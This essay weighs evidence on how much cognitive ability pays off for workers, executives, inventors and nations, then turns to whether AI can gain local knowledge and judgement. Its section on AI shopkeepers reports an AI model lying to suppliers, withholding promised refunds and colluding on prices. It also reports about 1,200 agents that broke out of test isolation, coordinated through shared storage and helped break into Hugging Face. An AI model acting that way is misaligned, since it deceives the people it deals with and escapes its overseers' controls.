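For more than twenty years, psychologists put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and his colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the earlier estimate was too high.

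If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and job performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Reviewers therefore adjust the observed correlation upwards. They had worked out the adjustment from studies of applicants, where it can be large, and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whose employers had almost never used the test to hire them, so those correlations needed little adjustment.

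A later review, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), covers 40,740 people in studies from this century and arrives at only 0.22. Some psychologists think that the new estimates correct too little, since nobody knows how much most of the samples had narrowed. The true figure could be somewhat higher, but a return to 0.51 looks unlikely. If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, the three estimates have these consequences:

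| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two workers is the better worker | Average performance of people hired from the top tenth of scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | 0.90 standard deviations above average |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.54 above |
| 0.22 | 57% | 0.39 above |

Scores on job knowledge tests correlate with job performance at 0.40, higher than scores on ability tests do. Interviews that ask everyone the same planned questions have the highest correlation, at 0.42. Able people learn a job faster, so a knowledge test partly measures ability, and its higher correlation doesn't clearly support Hayek's followers, who value knowledge of the particular case over general cleverness. Years of experience, which should bring local knowledge, correlate with performance at only 0.07.

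These studies also compare people who do the same job, so they can show whether abler surgeons are better surgeons, but not how much their ability helped them become surgeons.

### Earning money

Earnings capture more of that effect. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) matched the army cognitive test scores of about 1.2 million Swedish men with their tax records decades later. Men who had scored one standard deviation higher earned about 20% more from work and received about 75% more from interest, dividends and capital gains. The paper gives the second figure as 60% because it reads the gap directly off a logarithmic scale without converting it.

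Family background explains only part of the 20% pay gain. Between brothers, one standard deviation of ability still went with about 15% more pay. Most of the gain comes through education and occupation, since it shrinks to about 3% among men with the same education and kind of job. Universities and employers may be rewarding ability partly as a credential, so the 20% may not all reflect extra output.

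Test scores account for about 5% of the variation in earnings. Luck, character and everything else account for the rest. Army psychologists also interviewed each conscript and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. These ratings predicted pay about as well as cognitive ability did. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) found that the returns to extraversion have risen in Finland, most of all for lower earners.

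Investment returns are a small example of how an advantage compounds. Men with scores one standard deviation higher earned about 0.8 percentage points a year more on their listed shares between 2005 and 2007, when the average return was about 15%. If that lead lasted thirty years, they would have about a quarter more money than someone who started with the same sum. That advantage would be useful but far from runaway, and some of it would come at other investors' expense.

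### Inventing things

Invention depends on ability more than most careers do. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) combined army test scores, tax records and European patent applications for about 350,000 Finnish men, of whom 4,754 were inventors. It measured ability with puzzles about shapes and patterns, which the researchers consider less dependent on schooling than verbal or arithmetic tests. The highest scorers were five to six times as likely to invent something as men with middling scores, according to the researchers' summary of the study, *The social origins and IQ of inventors* (2017).

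The link also gets steeper towards the top. Aghion and colleagues estimate that if every man had scored in the top tenth for IQ, the chance of becoming an inventor would have risen by 183% and the chance of becoming a doctor by 86%, while the chance of becoming a lawyer would not have risen. The first figure assumes there would be enough laboratories and research jobs for them all. IQ accounts for 66% of the variation their model explains and parents' education for 16%, according to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017). The model leaves out a great deal, including luck, so these are not shares of everything that makes someone an inventor.

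Ability and family money complement each other in producing inventors. A boy of average ability would be more likely to invent something if his father were rich instead of poor, but the gain is more than three times as large for a boy with one of the highest ability scores. Even in Finland, where university is free, some very able boys apparently never become inventors because their families have too little money.

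Patents are a rough measure, since a trivial one counts as much as an important one. We can also learn little from them about who benefits, and the inventor may not, as with Trevithick.

### Running a large company

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, tests whether the heads of the largest companies are among the cleverest people in the country, as they should be if high intelligence were the main requirement for success in business. It uses the army records of 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had run companies, and counts a company as large if it had assets of at least $1.3 billion.

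The typical head of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in psychologists' ratings of character, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Character received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. In this combined measure, a centimetre of height counts for almost as much as an IQ point.

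The typical large-company chief executive scored higher than 95% of men on the combined measure. But for every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred male managers who scored higher than that and didn't run a large company. Preference can't fully explain why they didn't, since they had chosen careers in management.

Large-company chief executives earned about twelve times as much as other men, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium. They explained even less of how companies changed when a new chief executive took over. But even a small difference in skill can lead to high pay. A decision that adds half a percent to the value of a $10 billion company is worth $50 million, so the owners might pay a great deal for someone with slightly better judgment. Pay can also rise without any change in talent. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in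 *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that wages in finance rose sharply while the measured ability of finance workers did not.

### Does ability stop mattering near the top?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that ability and pay rise together among most Swedish men, but that above a wage of about €60,000 a year, average ability stays flat at about one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Kording and Marinescu, in whose model intelligence runs into physical limits, cite this as evidence that the returns to intelligence flatten.

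The study compared 59,387 men's test scores at 18 or 19 with their pay between 35 and 45 (Fortune, 2023). According to the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), the top 1% therefore consists of only about 590 men, and these men may not yet have reached their peak earnings.

That second point can't explain the plateau, because a Finnish study that measured pay at the same ages found no plateau. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used records of up to 336,000 men who had both a test score and eleven full years of earnings, with more than 3,000 men in each percentile. Its curve looks much like the Swedish one for the lower 90% of earners, then gets steeper. Men in the top 1% of earners had an average score at the 80th percentile, 12 places above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, the average score rose by only eight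 places.

Terviö later repeated the analysis with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on over 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They report in their abstract that they found the same steepening in both countries. Tyler Cowen, who expects AI to have a modest effect on growth, posted the abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). He agrees with their finding and thinks the very best performers in almost any field are extremely smart.

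Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different. One possible reason is that the Swedish study used wages, whereas he also counted business income. An able Swede who owned his company and paid himself in dividends might therefore not appear among the top earners. Adams and her colleagues found that ability among chief executives kept rising with pay in a nearly straight line, which also makes a general Swedish plateau less likely. The larger studies are probably the better guide, but nobody has shown what was wrong with the smaller one.

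Both sides agree that in all three countries, the average man in the top 1% of earners is only about one standard deviation above the mean in ability. Many people with very high incomes are therefore no more than moderately clever, which seems to suggest that greater ability would not have helped them.

### Why moderately able leaders prove little

That inference is a mistake, as a simple example shows. Suppose success depends equally on four independent, normally distributed traits: reasoning, drive, charm and luck. A person's success is the sum of their four scores, each measured in standard deviations from the average.

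The total of the four traits has a standard deviation of 2, because independent variations partly cancel out. The most successful 0.1% of people have an average total of about 6.7. Since the traits count equally, each contributes a quarter of that, or about 1.7. The average member of this group therefore has an IQ of about 125, a level that about one person in twenty reaches.

Yet in this imaginary world an extra point of reasoning adds just as much to success at an IQ of 160 as at 100. The chance of joining the elite rises very steeply with ability:

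| IQ | Chance of being among the most successful one in a thousand |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 115 | 1 in 720 |
| 130 | 1 in 130 |
| 145 | 1 in 30 |
| 160 | 1 in 10 |

The elite's average IQ stays moderate because hardly anyone has an IQ of 160, and most of those who do aren't also unusually driven, charming and lucky. A much larger number of fairly clever people are strong enough in the other traits to join the elite.

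Luck can even make ability plateau among the most successful people. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. In the model, the most successful people are less skilled, on average, than the moderately successful. More skill still improves anyone's chances, but skilled people would do well even without a lucky start. People of middling skill are far more numerous, and a lucky start can carry some of them past the skilled.

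Data on real chief executives suggest that reasoning makes up less than a quarter of the mix. Adams and her colleagues' figures imply that about 150 of the 1.3 million men, or one in 9,000, ran large companies. If these were the men with the highest totals, and reasoning made up a quarter of the mix, their typical IQ would be about 130, but it was about 114. Under the same assumption about who became chief executives, an IQ of 114 would mean that reasoning made up about 6% of the mix. That is equivalent to a correlation with success of about 0.24, which is close to the newer estimates for ordinary jobs.

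A better way to test whether ability stops helping beyond some level is to start with people's scores and track how their lives turn out. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris, 2021) used four large surveys that had followed Americans and Britons for decades, and found no score above which more ability stopped helping or began to do harm. But surveys of the general population include few people with extreme scores, and many tests don't distinguish the able from the exceptional. The Swedish army, for example, graded conscripts from one to nine, and the top grade included everyone in the highest 4%.

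The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, avoided this problem by giving gifted children of about 13 a university entrance test designed for 17-year-olds. Children who would all have got full marks on an ordinary school test got widely different scores on this one. Researchers followed them for decades, and even within the top 1%, the higher scorers were more likely to earn doctorates, publish research and obtain patents. The children came from talent searches, so they probably had more encouragement than most, and the highest scorers may have had the most. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ability above an IQ of about 120 makes no difference.

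### Garett Jones's puzzle

These studies all measure what ability is worth to the person who has it. The economist Garett Jones noticed that it seems to be worth much more to countries. He reports in his research and his book *Hive Mind* (2015) that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher pay for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with about 6% higher income per person. By these figures, someone who scores 15 points higher than a neighbour earns about 16% more, and a country whose average is 15 points higher than another's has about 2.4 times the income per person.

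Garett Jones argues that able people make those around them more productive. Players at universities with higher entrance scores cooperated more in experiments where both sides do well if neither cheats. People who score higher also tend to be more patient, so a nation of them would save more and have more machinery per worker. He thinks they may also vote for better policies. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, relies on this argument when he says that smarter societies can coordinate to build space shuttles and semiconductors.

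Teamwork can produce a gap of this size by itself. Suppose, as in Michael Kremer's theory, that a product needs ten steps, each done by a different worker, and one mistake ruins it. If each worker is right 90% of the time, the team produces about 35 good items out of every 100. Replacing one worker with someone who is right 95% of the time raises that to 37, a gain of under 6%. Replacing all ten raises it to 60, a gain of 72%. An employer who considered each worker separately would see only the small gain.

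Some of the contrast between people and countries is statistical. Luck makes one person's income hard to predict, but it largely cancels out over millions of people, so national averages would be more closely correlated with test scores even if nobody's ability helped anyone else. But averaging can't explain why each extra point goes with six times as much extra income between countries as between people. Either people's ability does a lot to raise other people's incomes, or countries with higher scores are richer for other reasons.

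Critics have good reason to suspect other explanations for the link between national IQ and income. Many comparisons rely on national IQ tables that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries, some from small and unrepresentative samples, and estimated scores for 104 more from neighbouring countries' scores. Errors of that kind could easily make countries in the same region look alike in both ability and income.

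Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann used better data in *The Knowledge Capital of Nations* (2015), which compares results from international school tests in mathematics and science with the growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, enough to make them more than twice as rich after forty years. Years of schooling predicted little about growth after controlling for test scores. But school tests measure what pupils have learned as well as how easily they learn, so these results reflect knowledge and teaching at least as much as cognitive ability.

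Wealth may also raise scores, through better food, health and schools. In Terviö's records, the Finnish army's average score rose by the equivalent of about six IQ points between Finns born in 1962 and those born about thirteen years later, far too fast for genes to be the cause. If every point raised national income by 6%, this rise alone would have made Finland over 40% richer. It is at least as likely that Finland's growing wealth raised the scores.

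Hanushek and Woessmann tried to deal with this by looking at immigrants in the United States. Those educated in countries with high test scores earned more than those educated in countries with low scores, but there was no such difference among immigrants from the same countries who were educated in America. This suggests that the skills taught in school raise pay, but it doesn't show that they raise the productivity of everyone nearby.

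Garett Jones and Joel Schneider also found that immigrants in America earned about 1% more for each point of their home country's average IQ. Most of the 6% difference between countries therefore doesn't move with the worker. It must come from the country the worker left, either from the abilities of other people there or from its courts, government and firms. Good institutions could raise both schooling and income, and countries such as Korea, where one population was split between two systems, show how much institutions matter. The international figures can't separate the effect of institutions from the effect of other people's abilities, so 6% is better read as an upper limit on the effect of a point of ability than as an estimate of it.

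### Outside the human range

A one-standard-deviation rise in ability goes with 20% more pay. If the trend continued, a rise of ten standard deviations would go with about six times as much pay, which is half the premium that Swedish chief executives earn. This figure is unreliable because no person has ever been ten standard deviations above the average. Pay might level off just beyond the highest human scores, or it might rise steeply once a mind could do things that no person can.

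Human data are also a poor guide to what cognitive ability is worth on its own, because people who have more of it tend to have other valuable traits too. In the Finnish records, cognitive scores have a correlation of 0.41 with a summary of traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Some of the apparent reward for reasoning may therefore be a reward for these traits, and a machine with a very high cognitive score might have none of them.

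The selection example assumes that the traits add up, so enough reasoning can make up for a lack of charm. If they multiply instead, as they do in Kremer's theory, someone with no charm achieves nothing however well he reasons. The two rules give similar results for people with moderate scores on everything, but a machine with enormous reasoning power and no authority would be very successful if the traits add up and nearly useless if they multiply.

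Hiring a clever person improves one step of a firm's production, but a clever machine can be copied, so it might improve many steps at once. In the ten-step example, a machine that could do only one step perfectly would raise output from 35 good items to 39, while one that could do all ten perfectly would raise it to 100.

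## Whether machines can acquire local knowledge and practical judgement

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange wanted a planning board to find prices by trial and error. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that he could now answer Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the economy's equations and produce the prices in less than a second. He called the market a "computing device of the preelectronic age" and said it was slow, swung back and forth, and might never reach the right prices.

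Lange was answering an early version of Hayek's argument, that nobody could in practice solve the many equations involved in planning an economy. By 1945 Hayek was asking where planners would get the numbers to put into those equations. Faster computers help planners solve the equations but don't help them get the numbers.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) illustrates the difference with simulations. An ordinary computer solved the equations for a network of 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second, so Lange was right about the arithmetic, at least for simple equations. The paper also compared three systems in a smaller invented economy of 150 industries. In the first, a planner received a slightly inaccurate report of what people wanted, worked out what each industry had to produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the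 second, 140 firms adjusted their prices and output over ten rounds. The third was a market with steadier prices and more protection against shortages.

The program scored each system on eleven kinds of failure, such as unmet demand, inequality and pollution, so lower scores are better. The planner averaged 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one. The planner beat both markets in all 15 simulated economies and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero ran as a check.

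But the program assigned firms to industries at random, which left about 60 of the 150 industries without a firm, and no firm could move into them. It gave the planner a complete table of what every industry needs from every other, along with a summary of local conditions. It also assumed that the planner never violated people's rights. Fernández Salguero lists these flaws himself and says the results don't establish that planning works better. Hayek never denied that a planner who was given the local knowledge would easily outperform a market.

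### If local knowledge could travel

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) considers whether AI could supply local knowledge. One of its examples is a café chain with a head office and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. A contract cannot specify this effort in advance, so she will make it only if she expects a share of the proceeds, and that share depends on who owns the café.

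Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each of the three parties receives what it would add on average if they joined the business in random order. A manager would arrive before head office half the time, so half of what she could earn alone counts towards her reward. If she owns the café and its ovens, everything she learns about her customers raises the amount she could earn alone. If head office owns them, she could earn nothing alone and has less reason to learn.

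Suppose first that the baker can't pass on her knowledge. Head office then gains nothing by owning her ovens, because it can't use them well without her. She should own them and make the decisions, as Hayek would have said.

The answer can change if AI records what she knows in a form that head office can use. Head office can then run the cafés together, perhaps by planning their stock and menus jointly. Let λ be the factor by which this coordination multiplies the value of her effort, and α the share of that value, before coordination, that she could get working alone. Leaving out what is the same in both cases, her incentive is λ/6 if head office owns the café and 1/6 + α/2 if she does. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

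λ > 1 + 3α

Head office also has stronger incentives when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could get a tenth of the value alone, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 1.3, and if she could get half, by more than 2.5.

Head office also needs enough attention to use what it receives. If it can keep track of only K cafés out of N, the condition becomes

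λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, a head office that can follow only ten of them must multiply value elevenfold through coordination to outperform local managers. If AI lets it follow all 100, a gain of just over 10% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

They find early signs of all this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies shops got instructions from software at headquarters on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across American private business, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by five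 to eight percentage points since the late 1990s.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and computers are only one possible cause, since big chains can also bargain for lower prices from suppliers. Cookie shops are also an easy case because they sell much the same thing everywhere. A more basic limitation is that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume in their model that λ is never below 1, which rules out a head office that makes things worse by interfering, as Scott's German foresters did.

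Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks knowledge could just as well flow the other way, from headquarters to local owners. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as that about marketing and supply chains, sits at headquarters, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. A restaurant owner with a good AI model could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it.

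In the café model, Goldfarb's argument amounts to a higher α, the share of value a manager could get alone. If AI raised α from 0.1 to 0.6, coordination would have to multiply value by 2.8 instead of 1.3 to justify central ownership. So the model can support either prediction, depending on whether AI does more for head offices or for the people who might leave them. Goldfarb expects wide access to AI because computers and the internet spread quickly. But people can have access to a tool without being independent. The many small sellers he mentions on Amazon's marketplace make their own business decisions but depend on a platform that Amazon runs.

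### Know-how that nobody can write down

All this assumes that machines can record local knowledge. That would be hard at the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The economics writer Noah Smith says on his blog Noahpinion that nobody knows how Zeiss makes them this smooth, including the people who work there.

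He infers this because nobody has stolen the method. He argues that Chinese hackers would have taken it if it existed as a blueprint, and that China would have paid a few former employees millions if they could explain it. Instead, many workers each use different small tricks, often without noticing, so no one person has much to sell. He thinks Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have a similar advantage after four decades of practice.

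The lack of a successful copy is only indirect evidence for Smith's view, because a rival would also need Zeiss's specialised equipment and long partnership with ASML. But Polanyi's light-bulb machine failed for a year in Hungary while an identical one worked in Germany, which suggests that Smith is right about how much know-how can matter.

Smith thinks AI could weaken this kind of protection. An American rare-earth refiner might give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and put sensors throughout the plant. A model could compare thousands of small differences in technique with the results, and suggest changes to try. Most would fail, but the plant would keep the few that worked and start another round. Smith says this would depend more on processing a lot of data quickly than on great intelligence.

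Recording alone would not be enough, because a model can't learn from the sensors what would happen if workers did something none of them has ever done. Smith's refiner therefore has to experiment, which takes time and spoils material. Zeiss would probably benefit first, because a rival can't put sensors on Zeiss's workers. But its know-how would then be in a computer file, which a thief could copy, so a company that relies on secrecy might sensibly refuse to record its best workers.

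A model can use know-how without putting it into words. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that this is the main difference between AI and older software. Programmers had to write down the rules that older software followed, whereas AI learns patterns from examples, much as an apprentice does. The know-how is stored in the model's internal numbers, where it is "codifiable to machines but not humans", and every copy of the model has it.

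In the interview that Joy quoted, Tyler Cowen wondered whether an AI's knowledge could be tacit at all, since it is software, or whether it must be, since its own makers can't read it. Ide and Talamàs's account helps answer this, since it treats the knowledge as hard to explain but easy to copy. The ease of copying matters because tacit knowledge has protected workers and firms mainly by being hard to copy.

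There is some evidence that machines can acquire local knowledge in office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support staff whose employer gave them suggested replies from a model that had learned from past conversations. New and less skilled workers improved most, while the best hardly improved. The most likely explanation is that the model passed on habits that the best workers had never written down. But support conversations are already text, unlike physical work such as polishing a mirror. Ide and Talamàs say only that AI-powered robots may learn that kind of work in the future.

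Ide and Talamàs also work out who would gain from AI. In their model, people with less knowledge do the routine work and pass difficult cases to people with more. If AI can only give advice, it helps the least knowledgeable most, because they get cheap help and keep their jobs. If it can also do the work itself, total output is higher but the most knowledgeable gain most.

### Knowledge that does not exist yet

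Followers of Hayek reply that even complete records contain only knowledge of the past. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues this at length, starting with a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong, perhaps from his posture or a change in how he talks, but couldn't list the signs. The institute accepts that a model might learn to detect them from video. After all, Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves.

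But somebody has to decide what to record, and may leave out the handshake that mattered. The bank manager also has to weigh her reputation, the client's trust and the bank's money against one another without a formula, and she will suffer if she gets it wrong. The institute concludes that more computing power can't overcome these limits.

This part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because the bank could compare the manager's predictions with a model's and see which better identified the loans that went bad. If the model's were better, it wouldn't matter much that it had never met the borrowers. Having a reputation to lose makes a manager careful, but it can also make her so timid that she turns down good loans.

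The institute's better example is Sony's Walkman. In 1979 Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched a portable tape player that couldn't record. Colleagues objected, and surveys suggested that nobody wanted one, but Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. Customers came to want a Walkman partly because they could see and try one, so no survey in 1978 could have found that demand.

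Lange had made the same point when he wrote that the television industry created the demand for televisions. He concluded that governments should take long-term investment away from the market, because today's prices can't reflect wants that don't exist yet. But today's data can't reflect them either, so Lange's computer would have had the same difficulty. He also admitted that the market would have to confirm the computer's forecasts of what people would buy.

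The Walkman is a strong argument against planners who try to calculate everything from records, but a much weaker one against a machine that can launch products and see what sells. Such a machine could watch people on beaches, as Morita did, and test its guess with a small production run. It would need money and permission to risk losing it. A firm that guesses wrong loses its own capital, whereas a government that has abolished prices makes everyone share the losses from its mistakes and has no rival to learn from.

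Thinking Machines, an American AI company, agrees with Hayek. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (July 2026) argues that central planning fails because of the nature of productive knowledge, not because planners lack intelligence, and that any attempt to gather such knowledge for one central AI faces the same problem. It treats chess and mathematics as exceptions, where intelligence alone is enough. The company has an interest in this view because it gives away its model and offers a platform on which customers can adapt it, according to *Inkling* (2026). Its business also depends on models being able to absorb a customer's local knowledge, so it objects to putting all that knowledge in one place and can hardly think that machines are unable to acquire it.

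Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede part of the argument that AI in everyone's hands would make an economy harder to plan. They write that even if machines made every decision, those machines would multiply the situations a central model has to consider, so local machines might need the freedom to act. The planner's AI would improve too, and nobody has shown which side would gain more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect more centralisation overall.

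### Machines that run shops and take on freelance work

Researchers have begun to test practical judgement directly by giving AI models a business to run. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves.

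It failed to make a profit, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call some of its choices comically bad. Customers talked it into discounts. It sold metal cubes at a loss and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15. It also asked people to pay into an account that did not exist.

A lack of local knowledge explains little of this. The model lost money on the cubes because it quoted prices without doing any research, and the customer had told it what they would pay for the soft drinks. It seems to have shown poor judgement by being careless and too eager to please, and training a model to be helpful might well encourage that eagerness. The evidence is limited, though, because its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing it, and no human ran the same shop for comparison.

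Later that year, Anthropic reported that newer models with better record-keeping mostly avoided losses. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. One journalist used a forged document that appeared to come from the company's board. Human shopkeepers also make mistakes, but few would be persuaded to give away most of their stock.

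Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which makes it easier to compare models. In the second edition, released in November 2025, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, bargain and keep track of deliveries. The best model at launch finished with about $5,500, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make around $63,000.

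In an earlier edition of the test, models sometimes misread a delivery date and never recovered. One reported its daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Claude Opus 4.6 had different faults. It promised refunds that it didn't pay, lied to suppliers and agreed with rival machines to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and by that standard it did well. A shopkeeper with good practical judgement would have known that the owner of a real business would not want such conduct. A higher score on the test therefore doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

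The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, covers more kinds of work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project had typically taken a freelancer more than ten hours. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

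Many failures were basic. Agents delivered damaged files, videos that stopped after a few seconds, and drawings of a house that didn't match from one view to the next. The clients had written down what they wanted, so a lack of local knowledge can't explain much of this. The agents mostly lacked craft and didn't check their work before sending it, as a professional would. These faults are probably easier to fix than a lack of judgement, and the agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's. The 2.5% is therefore a useful baseline for measuring progress, but a poor guide to what AI can do now.

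### Billions of copies

We can't infer much about an economy of AIs from one AI shopkeeper. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Cowen that billions of copies of a model might form their own decentralised order, but he was assuming that they would work well together. Copies of one model also start out knowing the same things, so they would have little to learn from one another until they had worked in different places.

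*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) studies when such teams would outperform people. It separates competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (how well workers build on what their colleagues do). In its main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's weaker skill limits its competence, so either of them working alone has a competence of only 1.8. Together they average 5 at both tasks and have a competence of 5. Smith's pin-makers had the same kind of advantage over a lone worker. An AI that scored 2 at both tasks would beat either the coder or the writer alone but fall far short of the pair.

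Coordination determines how large a firm should be. Bigger firms can divide work more finely, but people spend more time on meetings and lose information in handing work over. If c is the average coordination score, output per worker in the example is highest when

number of workers = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

A typical human score of 0.75 gives a best size of six. A score of 0.9 gives about 17, and 0.99 gives 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. If AI scored 1 or above, one giant firm would supply any market large enough to absorb its output, even if the AI was only moderately good at the work itself.

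This is close to the opposite of what Patel imagined. On this view, a decentralised order of many firms exists partly because people coordinate badly in large groups. Copies that coordinated perfectly would have little need for a market among themselves, so billions of them might look more like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's all-seeing head office than like Hayek's traders. Imas and colleagues stress that the formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured c for real AI agents.

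So far AI agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. In other tests they cite, adding agents made performance 39% to 70% worse on plans where each step depends on the last. They also cite research in which adding agents helped about half as much as letting a single agent think for longer.

A more worrying case occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, supposedly in isolation from one another. They found shared storage, turned it into a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had designed this organisation, so in that sense it was the kind of decentralised order Patel had in mind.

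But according to Imas and colleagues, the agents had organised themselves around false beliefs about how the test would be graded. Traders also copy one another's mistakes, sometimes for years, but those who act on a false belief tend to lose money and eventually have to stop. The agents seem to have had no such check. Patel's billions of copies would probably need something like prices, property and the risk of failure to correct their errors as well as a market does.

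## How far better reasoning can predict the world

Even a machine that had learned everything the fishmonger, the cook and the caretaker know would sometimes be wrong about the future. Better reasoning could prevent some of its mistakes, but the rest are irreducible. If irreducible error makes up most of the total, a far more intelligent forecaster will do only slightly better than a good human one.

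Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Low scores are good. Suppose the available information gives a minister a 70% chance of resigning this month. If p is that best possible probability and q is the forecaster's own, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term, here 0.21, is the irreducible error, and the second is the error added by bad reasoning. A forecaster who simply says 50% can expect a score of 0.25, so perfect reasoning would reduce his error by only 16%. A colleague who has seen the minister's draft resignation letter can do much better, because her information gives a different p. The first term is irreducible only for someone who learns nothing new, and part of intelligence is knowing where to look for new information.

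### Chaos

In a chaotic system, even much better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little, because small initial errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they reach a certain size. If meteorologists made the initial errors a thousand times smaller, the errors would take about ten more doublings, or twenty days, to reach that size, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. Making them a million times smaller would extend the original forecast by only about forty days.

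The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in predicting the real atmosphere grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days, after which weather forecasts become random. A more intelligent machine might build a better model of the atmosphere, but it could not deduce the exact temperature everywhere from thermometers miles apart.

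Chaos makes details harder to predict than averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 9 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and a farmer or an insurer may not need to know more than that.

Nobody has measured how fast forecasting errors grow in human affairs, but skill seems to extend the range of forecasts more there than it does for the weather. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study of "superforecasters", the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

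### Thinking and finding out

Reasoning works best when the problem already contains all the information needed to solve it. Both chess players can see the whole board, and a mathematician has all the facts she needs. A programmer can run his code and see within seconds whether it works. Clifford Sosin, an investor quoted in Noahpinion, says that answers in mathematics and coding are also easy to check.

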